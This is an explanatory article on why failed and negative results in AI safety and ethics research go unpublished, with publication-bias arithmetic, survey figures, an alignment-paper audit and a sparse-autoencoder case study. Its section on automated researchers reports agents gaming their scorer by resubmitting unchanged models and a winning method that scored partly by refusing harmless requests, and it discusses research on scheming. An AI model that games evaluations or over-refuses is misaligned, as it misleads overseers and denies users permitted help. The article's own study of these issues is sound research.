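# Publication of failed and negative results in AI safety and ethics research

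## What counts as a negative result, and how selective publication misleads

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. AI ethics research studies how those systems treat people and which values they learn from the material they are trained on. Researchers in both fields run many experiments. For example, one team might build a safeguard (any measure meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour by an AI system) and test whether it works, while another might train a model on people's moral judgements and check what the model learned. Many of these experiments produce a negative result, which is a finding that a method did not work, that the evidence did not support a hypothesis, or that an earlier claim did not hold up.

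Researchers in many sciences publish negative results less often than successes. This matters in AI safety because developers choose safeguards partly by reading published research. If ten groups try a safeguard and only the one group that saw it work publishes, a developer who searches the literature will find one paper in favour and none against.

### Kinds of negative result

Statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference between the conditions being compared. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) urge machine learning researchers to publish more of their failures. The null hypothesis in their field, they write, is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. They count a result as negative when the experiment gives no grounds for rejecting that hypothesis.

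That definition covers several different situations. The simplest is the null result, in which a test finds no statistically detectable difference. The strength of a null result as evidence depends on the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a safeguard halves a model's rate of harmful answers, from 10% to 5%. A trial with 100 prompts in each condition has only about a one in four chance of detecting this, so a null result would be very weak evidence against the effect. With 1,000 prompts in each condition, the chance rises to about 99%, and a null result would be good evidence that the safeguard does not have an effect of that size.

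A method can also do something useful and still lose to its baseline, the simpler or existing method researchers compare it with. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (Borji, 2017) describes some examples. In 2015, a program that just copied the caption of the most similar stored image outperformed the best captioning systems of the time. Several models built to predict where people look in a picture do worse than a plain blob at its centre.

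Other negative results concern published claims. A replication repeats a study, usually with different researchers, to see whether its result holds, and sometimes it does not. One example comes from Borji's own field. Alfred Yarbus had suggested, on anecdotal evidence, that a person's eye movements reveal what task the person is doing. Greene and Wolfe tried to predict people's tasks from where their eyes came to rest, and failed. Borji then repeated the work with more parameters and more data and concluded that Yarbus had been right, and several later studies agreed. Others could check the negative result only because Greene and Wolfe had published it.

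Borji distinguishes all of this from what he calls "no result", where the work is incomplete or wrong because it has too few participants, no control condition, or faulty measurements or analysis. Such an experiment gives no evidence for or against the hypothesis, though researchers may learn something from it about how to run experiments.

A negative result can also be a mathematical proof that no method can do what people hoped for. The best-known case in AI ethics concerns risk scores, such as those some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examined three requirements that each seem fair. The first is that scores should be accurate in every group, so that of the people with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend. The second is that the average score of people who go on to reoffend, x, should be the same in every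 group. The third is that the average score of people who do not reoffend, y, should also be the same in every group. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, the first requirement makes the group's average score p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If two groups have different values of p, a single x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the score predicts everyone perfectly. Otherwise, no score can meet all three requirements. A designer who knows the proof can stop searching for such a score and start debating which requirement to give up.

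### Which failures are worth publishing

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, sorts failed experiments by their cause. Type A is a methodological failure, in which the researchers used the wrong statistical test, used too small a sample, or did not control for a known confounder. Type B is a substantive null result, in which a sound experiment came out negative, such as a well-powered trial that finds no effect or a careful replication that does not reproduce the original finding. Type C is ambiguous because nobody can tell whether the effect is absent or the experiment was done poorly.

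Lee thinks a substantive null is almost always informative. A methodological failure is worth a paper only when the mistake is common enough that describing it would stop others from repeating it. Trehan and Chopra (2026) offer a recent example that seems to pass this test. They tried four times to have a chain of AI agents write a machine learning paper from start to finish, and three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. They identified six recurring faults, including a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure. Many other groups are building similar systems and can use this list of faults.

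Lee gives no rule for ambiguous cases, though many failures in AI are ambiguous. When a new training method performs worse than its baseline, the method may be bad, or its inventors may have chosen poor settings. Greene and Wolfe's study would have looked like a substantive null when it was published. Lee also admits that no one has checked whether different readers would classify the same failures in the same way.

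Other authors judge a negative result by what a reader would learn from it. Borji asks whether anyone should write a paper to report that a neural network did not converge after 10 passes through its training data when people normally use 100, and the answer is presumably no. Karl and colleagues want reviewers of a failed new method to ask whether the failure was surprising and how far the researchers got in explaining it. They think an obvious failure is rarely worth publishing, except perhaps where demonstrating it took immense effort and nobody had done so conclusively. Both tests are sensible, but favouring surprising failures over dull ones is also a form of selective publication. Dull failures can still matter a good deal to someone adding up all the trials of a safeguard.

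### The file drawer, in numbers

Publication bias occurs when a study's chance of being published depends on its results. Borji traces the term to Theodore Sterling in 1959. In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal wrote of the "file drawer" where researchers leave studies that found nothing. Studies can go unpublished without anyone lying. Researchers drop a disappointing project and start another, or submit it and meet a reviewer who finds it dull. Some make the project publishable by trying different analyses until one comes out well, or by rewriting the hypothesis to fit the data.

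Two small calculations show how much damage this can do when every individual study is honest and competent. By convention, many researchers accept a false-positive rate of 5%: if a safeguard does nothing, a test will still make it look effective one time in twenty. Let 20 teams independently test the same useless safeguard. Each has a 95% chance of getting the right answer, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36%. The chance that at least one team reports a success is therefore

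1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Suppose 20 teams test a safeguard that does nothing, and one team gets a positive result by chance. If only that team publishes, the only published paper will be a properly conducted study that supports the safeguard. A reader who could see all 20 results would not be persuaded, because one success in 20 is what chance predicts at a 5% significance threshold. The same problem arises when one team tests 20 variants of a safeguard and publishes only the best result.

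In the second calculation, 100 different safeguards are tested once each, and 10 of them work. With a power of 80%, the tests pick out 8 of the 10 that work. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they also pick out, on average, 4.5 of the 90 that don't. So about 12.5 safeguards look successful, but 4.5 of those, or 36%, are useless. The other 87.5 results are negative, and only 2 of them are wrong. In this example negative results are far more trustworthy than positive ones, but they are the ones that go unpublished.

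The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table has 10 working and 90 useless safeguards throughout, but varies the power, the number of tests and the rule for believing that a safeguard works.

| Tests of each safeguard | Working ones believed in | Useless ones believed in | Share useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 80% power | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| One test, 30% power | 3 | 4.5 | 60% |
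| Five tests, 80% power; readers see only successes and believe any of them | 10 | 20.4 | 67% |
| Five tests, 80% power; readers see every result and want at least three successes | 9.4 | 0.1 | 1% |

The last two rows describe the same experiments. When only successes are published, doing five times as much research makes the published record less accurate, because each useless safeguard gets five chances to pass by luck. When every result is published, the extra research nearly eliminates the errors. The table simplifies real research, where teams share data and methods, so their mistakes are not independent, and nobody knows what share of proposed safeguards work. But if a field grows quickly while hiding its failures, its published record will probably come to resemble the third row.

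### Evidence from other sciences

In the best-known measurements, which Lee summarises, Daniele Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007. The share reporting a positive result passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It is hard to believe that scientists had just become good at guessing which hypotheses are true, because with a statistical power of 80%, even a science in which every hypothesis was true would get positive results only 80% of the time.

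A count of published papers cannot show how many studies went unpublished. That requires a list of the studies people actually ran. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed up a set of social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found, in Lee's account, that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. This is stronger evidence than a count of published papers, and it shows that much of the loss happens before an editor can reject anything. Evidence also comes from registered reports in psychology, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. They contain far fewer positive findings than ordinary papers do.

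*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* describes the obstacles researchers face, based on a Springer Nature survey of 11,069 of them across the sciences. It includes answers from 1,489 people who had obtained null results and thought such results important to share, but had not tried to share them. Of these, 69% expected journals to reject their results, 52% did not know where to submit, and 37% had not known that a journal would publish a null result at all. Fewer worried about how their peers would see them (21%), about feeling like a failure (16%) or about their careers (13%). Another 9% said that their institution or funder did not allow them to share the results.

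Researchers seem to overestimate the chance of rejection, though it is hard to say by how much. In a Springer Nature survey, 58% of the 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results said a journal eventually accepted their latest one, and 37% said it was ultimately rejected. Springer Nature did not ask how many attempts this took or how positive papers fare by comparison. One American physicist said that three journals rejected a null-result paper before a fourth accepted it, and that a positive result usually takes one submission. The physicist's colleagues never saw the published paper and kept describing the disproved idea as plausible but untested.

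*The benefits of sharing null results*, from the same survey, covers 1,228 authors whose latest null-result paper had been accepted by a journal. Of these, 72% reported some good outcome and 20% some bad one. Twenty per cent thought the paper had helped their career, while 6% thought it had done harm. The harm can be serious, as when another physicist lost a grant for showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. These figures probably overstate the benefits of publishing, since people who care about null results are more likely to answer a survey about them, and authors who never got a paper accepted are excluded. Even so, researchers who hold back seem to fear the journals more than the experience of published authors justifies.

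### The complaint within AI

Computer scientists have complained for half a century about how their field handles failure. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked several bad habits of AI researchers. He confessed to the same faults and declined to balance the criticism with praise, writing that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper." One of his targets was the paper about a program that its author had built only in a preliminary version. Ireson-Paine, in a later summary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes how a researcher writes version I of a program, identifies its shortcomings, and then behaves as though this were the same as having written version II. Further research on the problem suffers, presumably because the problem now looks solved and nobody has reported plainly that version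 I did not solve it.

The profession did respond now and then. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a workshop, AAAI's *What Went Wrong and Why*, on the premise that failures reveal hidden assumptions and design flaws, and AI Magazine (2008) took up the theme in its summer issue, with articles on projects that had gone awry. These were exceptions, and in 2024 Karl and colleagues were still making the basic case for machine learning. (They admit that some of their own papers had met with rejection for uncompetitive results, and that this was frustrating.)

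They argue that predictive performance has become a stand-in for a paper's worth because reviewers can measure it more easily than significance or novelty. But it is a poor measure of worth. In several machine learning competitions, the winner's margin was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Other researchers examined the 62 most promising of 2,212 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19 and found no clinically useful model. Rewarding papers for beating the best existing score also discourages people from trying risky ideas and re-testing old ones, and it favours whoever can afford the most computing power.

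### Arguments for publishing

The most common argument for publishing failures is that it saves other people from repeating them. Karl and colleagues compare a research community without published failures to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback. There is some direct evidence that publishing them prevents repetition. In the Springer Nature survey, 27% of respondents said they had changed a planned study to avoid duplicating someone's null result, and 13% said they had cancelled one. An American materials scientist recalled publishing data which showed that one line of work on removing sulphur from coal was continuing only because of false positives. Research in that area then essentially stopped. The paper had many readers but few citations, because hardly anyone was left in the area to cite it, so its citation count understates its effect.

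Publishing negative results also helps readers form accurate beliefs, as the table above shows. A developer deciding whether to rely on a safeguard needs to know how many tests it failed as well as how many it passed, even if nobody was ever going to repeat the experiment.

Failures can also reveal a weakness early and suggest how to fix it. Karl and colleagues give two examples. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors analysed why recurrent neural networks, which process sequences step by step, had trouble learning connections between distant steps. The training signal shrank as it passed back through the network. Three years later Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a design meant to fix this problem. Adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them, began as an awkward observation in a 2014 paper and grew into a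 research field that has made networks more robust. Lecturers now use both discoveries to explain why later methods are designed as they are.

These examples are weaker evidence than they might seem, because both concern weaknesses in methods that many people already used, and Karl and colleagues concede that such papers get through review more easily. New methods that never worked are the neglected category, and the case for publishing those results rests mainly on saving researchers effort and keeping their beliefs accurate. The distinction between new and widely used methods matters somewhat less in AI safety than elsewhere, because a safeguard can quickly go from first proposal to wide use, even if an early failure went unreported.

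### Objections and replies

Sceptics point out that a failure may reflect only the researchers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong settings or leaving a bug in their code. Karl and colleagues answer that positive results have the same problem in reverse, since a small improvement may come from a lucky setting or a convenient choice of test data. That is true, but one solid demonstration shows that a method can work, whereas a failure covers only the versions that somebody tried. Researchers who report a failure can answer the objection better by publishing their code, listing the settings they tried, stating the statistical power of the test, and showing that the same set-up detects an effect already known to be real. Readers need this information to tell a substantive null from an ambiguous one.

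Writing also takes time. In the Springer Nature survey, 26% of respondents thought the benefits of a null-result article were not worth the work. A Danish medical researcher spent six months revising a paper for one journal, which rejected it, and then two more years trying 11 others. Not every failure needs a full article, and Karl and colleagues suggest that researchers describe failed attempts in a short section or appendix of a paper about something that succeeded. This takes little work, but people with no other reason to open that paper will miss the information, and it doesn't help with projects in which nothing succeeded. Lee remarks that a system for publishing failures solves nothing if nobody uses it, but leaves the problem of labour and incentives open.

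A third worry is that publishing failures would produce too many papers. Borji reports this as the "cluttered office" objection, that readers facing heaps of papers can no longer tell the good from the bad. Lee, though enthusiastic about publishing failures, agrees that an uncurated mass of low-effort reports could be worse than the present silence. He argues that leaving failures in the file drawer made sense when finding a relevant one took more effort than trying again, but that it no longer does because large language models can search and compare huge numbers of documents in seconds. He adds that models trained on a literature full of successes may overestimate the chances of new experiments, and that records of failure could correct this. He proposes experiments to test both ideas but has not run them. He is probably right about searching, but the hard part of using a failure report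 is deciding whether to believe it, and a fast search through thousands of careless reports does not help with that decision. The objection therefore applies to publishing every failure in any form, and much less to publishing careful reports.

Karl and colleagues also consider whether publishing negative results would create a new bias, in favour of failures that are fashionable or fit a popular story. They reply that positive results already have this problem and that matters would get no worse. They may be right, but their reply concedes that a literature with a few well-chosen failures in it is still a selected literature. The arithmetic of the 20 teams also applies in reverse. If 20 teams test a safeguard that does work, each with 80% power, about four will find no effect, and a journal that printed only those four would mislead its readers just as badly.

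## How much goes unreported in AI safety and ethics

Annie Franco and her co-authors could count missing null results in the social sciences because they had a list of the experiments a funder had paid for. Such a list seldom exists in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility* that AI journals and conferences do not require researchers to register experiments in advance. They also say that AI researchers rarely publish negative results, but they give no count. Anyone who wants a count has to estimate it from the papers that were published.

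### A count from fluid dynamics

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) counted how often papers reported negative results in a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids. Standard programs solve these equations to predict, for instance, how air flows over a wing, but they can be slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard program, and found 82. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that the network was faster, four reported that it was slower, and two reported similar or mixed results.

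Many of the wins came from unfair comparisons. A fair test compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard program also gets faster when its user accepts a less accurate answer. It also uses a standard method that suits the equation, since a poor choice can be hundreds of times slower than the best one. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one of these rules and so used a weak baseline. That figure is probably a little low, because the reviewers passed a paper on any rule they were unsure about. They also reran the comparisons from ten papers with a stronger baseline, and the standard program did better in seven. One network that its inventors had described as 12 times faster was between 35 and 500 times slower. The most cited network in the review was still faster, but by about 7 times instead of 1,000.

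Some of the missing negative results were published as positive results because researchers chose a baseline that was easy to beat.

McGreivy and Hakim also read the abstracts of a random sample of papers from the wider field. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned any experimental result, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both good and bad, and none mentioned only bad.

They also drew a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular design that specialists know to be much slower than standard programs at this task. Only 5 (8%) compared speed with a standard method in the abstract, against 61 (80%) of the 76 papers whose authors claimed to beat a standard method. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the 76 came from a review that included only papers that compared speeds somewhere. Only 7 of the 60 did so, and 5 of those 7 made the comparison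 in the abstract, which is close to the 80%. The other 53 are more telling, because their readers never learn from the paper that the method is slow. Some of those authors may have had other uses in mind where speed matters less, but that is unlikely to explain all 53.

The two reviewers say that they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof, and that they looked only at fluids. Their 79% figure should not be applied to AI safety, because choosing a strong baseline for a fluid equation takes specialist knowledge that many machine learning researchers lack, and safety researchers are prone to different mistakes. But researchers in both fields can choose a baseline after seeing their results, and they submit to many of the same conferences.

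### Ten alignment papers

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, has started a count within alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with keeping a system's aims and behaviour acceptable to people. The registered plan is to draw at least 30 papers at random and have two people code each one. So far, the only results are from a pilot of ten papers that Navaie coded alone. Four were about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's ratings), three about safety evaluations or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), two about interpreting the inner workings of networks, and one about robustness.

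| What Navaie looked for | Papers, out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0 to 27.8% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8 to 68.7% |
| A substantive discussion of limitations | 9 | 59.6 to 98.2% |

The intervals show how little ten papers can settle. When a sample of n papers contains no examples of something, the formula Navaie used puts the upper limit on its true share at

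3.84 / (n + 3.84),

which for ten papers is 27.8%. Suppose that half of all alignment papers had independent verification. The chance of drawing ten without it would be 0.5^10, about one in a thousand, so the pilot is strong evidence against that. If one paper in five had it, the chance would be 0.8^10, or 11%, and nobody should rule out something on the strength of an 11% coincidence. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field, which is right if "common" means more than about a quarter of papers. If the full sample of 30 also contained none, the upper limit would drop to 11%.

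These intervals account only for sampling error, not for coding mistakes, which a second coder might have caught. The zero also probably makes alignment research look somewhat less checked than it is, because other people usually replicate a result after its publication, so a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself. It could cite an outside audit, but none of the ten did. A better measure would follow papers for a few years after publication and count how many had their results re-tested.

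Of Navaie's measures, complete reporting is the most relevant to unreported failures. Even at the top of the interval, fewer than half of alignment papers would meet Navaie's standard for it. Nearly all the papers discussed limitations, though Navaie calls this a deliberately low bar. A limitations section usually describes where a method might fail, and it need not mention versions the authors tried and dropped.

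All four papers that reported worst-case results were about attacks or robustness. None of the six papers on RLHF or interpretability reported any. The sample includes no AI ethics papers, so it gives no figure for that field.

### Why a failed test means more in safety

Most machine learning researchers want to show that a system can do something, so a success usually proves more than a failure does. Safety researchers often have to show that a system will not do something, even when somebody is trying to make it, and in that case a failure can prove more. For example, one confirmed harmful answer refutes the claim that a safeguard stops every harmful answer, but a test that finds none covers only the prompts somebody tried.

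Showing that harmful answers are rare also takes many tests. By the formula above, 1,000 tests without a harmful answer are still consistent with a true rate as high as 0.38%, or 3,800 harmful answers in a million similar requests. Leaving out failures then badly distorts the estimate. Suppose a developer runs three batches of 1,000 prompts, finds no harmful answers in two of them and 30 in the third, and reports only the first two. A reader will put the rate below 0.2%. The full results give a rate of 1% and also show which prompts produced harmful answers, which someone repairing the safeguard needs to know.

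Navaie argues that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which Navaie offers as an analogy for how demanding a safety argument can be. AI developers could not calculate such a number because they lack long accident records and a settled list of ways their systems can fail. Their systems may also behave better in tests than in use, in which case even an honest record of clean tests would mislead.

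### Selection in both directions

McGreivy and Hakim attribute the shortage of negative results in their field to good intentions and bad incentives. People who apply machine learning to science want to find uses for it, and their jobs depend on the presumption that it is useful. A company that sells access to a model has a similar reason to publish the tests its safeguards passed rather than the ones they failed.

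By the same reasoning, researchers who study the dangers of AI have the opposite incentive. Suppose a researcher runs a scenario 200 times, and the model lies to its operators in one run. That transcript may bring press coverage and perhaps a grant, while the 199 dull runs bring neither. None of the studies above measured how often researchers leave out the dull runs, so this is an argument from incentives, but people readily accept the same argument about companies.

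In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who themselves study AI risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made a related criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system would covertly and strategically pursue aims its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urged people who study scheming to avoid these faults.

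A famous story from ape research shows the problem with anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Admirers took this as a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. To tell which, we would need a list of all the other pairs of signs she made, including the meaningless ones. At the end of the 1970s, Herbert Terrace's group reviewed videotapes of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that he had largely been imitating his teachers. Terrace had hoped to show the opposite, but he published the negative result.

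A transcript of a model lying raises the same difficulty. Even an accurate transcript can mislead readers unless they know how many times the researchers ran the scenario, how many versions of the prompt they tried first, and how often the model said the same false thing when it had nothing to gain.

One good reply to this criticism is that a single genuine case proves that a system can do something, which may be all a developer needs to know about a severe harm. Navaie quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's demand for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Another reply is that rare behaviour can still happen often when millions of people use a system. Something that happens once in 200 runs would happen 5,000 times in a million runs. A third is that red-teamers look for bad behaviour on purpose, as engineers do when they crash cars, so nobody should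 read their successes as a typical rate.

These arguments justify publishing the one alarming run but not leaving out the other 199, because a developer would respond differently to a fault that appears once in 200 runs than to one that appears once in 200,000. The replies also assume that the transcript shows what it seems to show, which is much of what Summerfield and colleagues disputed. A model may produce a deceptive sentence because it is pursuing a hidden aim, or because the prompt led it into a story about a deceptive machine. More runs with better comparisons can help distinguish these explanations. The critics' July 2025 argument was about research methods, so it would hold even if models do scheme, and it provides little evidence about systems built since.

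The two biases affect different claims, so they do not cancel out. If both exist, the literature exaggerates how often models misbehave and how well safeguards work. A policymaker who reads all of it could easily overestimate the danger and then pick the wrong remedy.

### The null result gap

Some of the readers of this literature are now AI systems. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, looks at "AI scientists", systems that search published papers, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. Chauhan shares Lee's worry that such systems will expect too many ideas to work. To measure how one-sided a literature is, Chauhan defines the null result gap, Δ:

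Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share of published hypotheses that are true, or that replicate).

Chauhan's main example is psychology. A large project repeated 100 published psychology studies, and about 36% of them replicated. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, then

Δ = 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

By this estimate, of every 100 published hypotheses, 92 look well supported but only 36 hold up, so a trusting reader would be wrong about 56. The 0.36 comes from real replications, but the 0.92 is an assumption, and a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. Chauhan also estimates 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and says that all three estimates, none of which concerns AI, indicate only a rough order of magnitude.

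In the earlier example of 100 safeguards, 10 worked and 12.5 looked successful, including 8 that did work. If researchers publish only the apparent successes, all the published safeguards appear to work but only 64% do, so the measured gap is 0.36. Publishing all 100 results shrinks the gap to 0.025, because 12.5% appear to work and 10% do.

Despite its name, the null result gap does not count unpublished null results. A field that published only true successes and left a thousand failures unpublished would have a gap of zero. An AI system reading that literature could trust every paper but would still waste time retrying ideas that had already failed.

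Chauhan argues that AI scientists make the problem worse at three stages. First, literature searches tend to return papers that support a hypothesis, because null results often use different words or do not appear in an abstract. Language models then turn mixed evidence into a confident summary. Finally, automated reviewers tend to prefer fluent and confident claims. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18. These are guesses loosely based on studies of related biases, and nobody has measured them in a working system. Using 1.1 for all three stages would give 1.33. AI scientists plausibly do make the problem worse, but the 2.18 figure is not evidence of how much.

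Chauhan's example of how this might go wrong is "ego depletion", the theory that self-control runs down with use. Many early papers supported it, but a large replication across several laboratories later found little sign of the effect. A system that retrieves only the early papers could propose a programme of research on it. A graduate student who had read too little could make the same mistake, but an AI system could produce thousands of such proposals before an expert had checked the first few. If its write-ups then enter the literature, later systems may count them as independent support.

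There is some evidence that records of failure are useful. Lee describes work by Alessandra Toniato and colleagues, who trained language models on failed chemical reactions as well as successful ones and found that the models predicted reaction outcomes more accurately. Chemistry is a favourable case, though, because the record of a reaction lists what went in and what came out, whereas the record of a failed safeguard will more often be ambiguous.

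### Did the automated researchers publish their failures?

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do safety research. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, invented ways of training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour.

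What the agents read seems to have shaped what they tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. They also learned from each other through a shared forum that listed every result, good or bad. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a run on sycophancy, the best score was 17.1%, compared with 23.3% with the forum. This comparison roughly tests whether a full record helps AI researchers, but there was only one run of each kind, scores vary between identical runs by more than this difference, and the forum contained successes as well as failures.

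The study reported its agents' losing methods only in part. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the software locked the text so that nobody could change the hypothesis afterwards, a little like a registered report. The researchers plotted the score of every method, including those they discarded for damaging a model's other abilities, and sorted 1,601 methods by type, but they printed only a few of the short papers in full. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, and describes the write-ups in the appendix as examples. Readers can therefore see how many methods lost and by how much, but cannot look up whether a particular idea was among them.

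A developer could learn more from several of the failures that *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) does report than from another winning score. A revised version describes a separate audit of models trained with some low-ranked methods. The lowest-ranked deception method audited had made the model worse than no training at all (8.1 against 7.5, where lower is safer). The winning method did no better in the audit than a middling one. In another test, the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the material a model reads. Their winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, 2% on a second benchmark it had not been tuned for, and −12% on a third. When agents worked on ten behaviours at once in a larger model, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring attempt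 because it had achieved its score partly by refusing harmless requests.

The winning scores are probably somewhat too high. Each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, and Chen and colleagues say that this biases it upwards, for the same reason that the best of 20 useless safeguards can look effective. The effect on other abilities is also less clear than it first appeared. Anthropic announced that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but according to the study's appendix, the score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but the test used only 200 prompts and could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times, although the ten tests shared the same prompts and so are not fully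 independent. The abstract of the first version said that the methods improved safety "while preserving general capability". The revised version adds the word "largely".

They also reported uneventful runs alongside alarming behaviour, as critics of the scheming research ask. A monitor checked 1,601 runs and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case random variation in the scoring produced a better number. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, since the same Claude model that powered the agents made the final check on each suspicious run.

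## Sparse autoencoders that lost to a simpler method

Developers mostly judge a model by its answers, but a model could answer well in testing and behave differently later. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, therefore look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. From 2023, many of them worked on a tool called the sparse autoencoder. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders tested them against a much simpler tool, the linear probe. The linear probe performed better, and the team published the result and changed its plans.

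### Two ways to read a model's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand, called activations. The list holds a lot of information about the text, but each number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so people cannot interpret the numbers one at a time.

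A linear probe detects a single property, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. A researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the model's activations x₁ to xₙ for each, and finds the weights w₁ to wₙ that best separate the two groups. The probe's output is just a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A high score means the property is probably present. Probes need little extra compute, since the model has to compute the activations anyway, but they detect only properties that somebody has thought of and labelled examples of.

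A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small neural network that rewrites the list x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + d

Here A and D are tables of weights, a and d are lists of constants, and f sets small or negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

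The squared term is the error in rebuilding x. The sum in brackets grows as more entries become active, so a larger λ pushes the network to use fewer of them. Researchers call each entry of z a feature. One autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), trained on a small Google model, turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. To learn what a feature stands for, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly.

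Sparse autoencoders rest on the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than it has activations per token. It could do this by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own mixture of activations, as long as any one piece of text involves only a few concepts. If so, an autoencoder might recover all of these concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes the early successes behind the excitement. Researchers found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Safety researchers hoped the method would help them detect when a model was being deceptive or only pretending to share its developers' aims.

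Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an autoencoder's features with. Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations, which does not show that they are useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for studies of practical tasks. They found only a few in which autoencoders had helped, and knew of just two that reported they had not.

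### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to reveal something as subtle as deception, they should already be useful for something. They tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, because anyone could score that task without caring about interpretability.

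They expected autoencoders to do best on out-of-distribution prompts, meaning prompts unlike those used in training. An ordinary "dense" probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features, perhaps for danger or violence, would have less opportunity to do this and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

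The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single feature could fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

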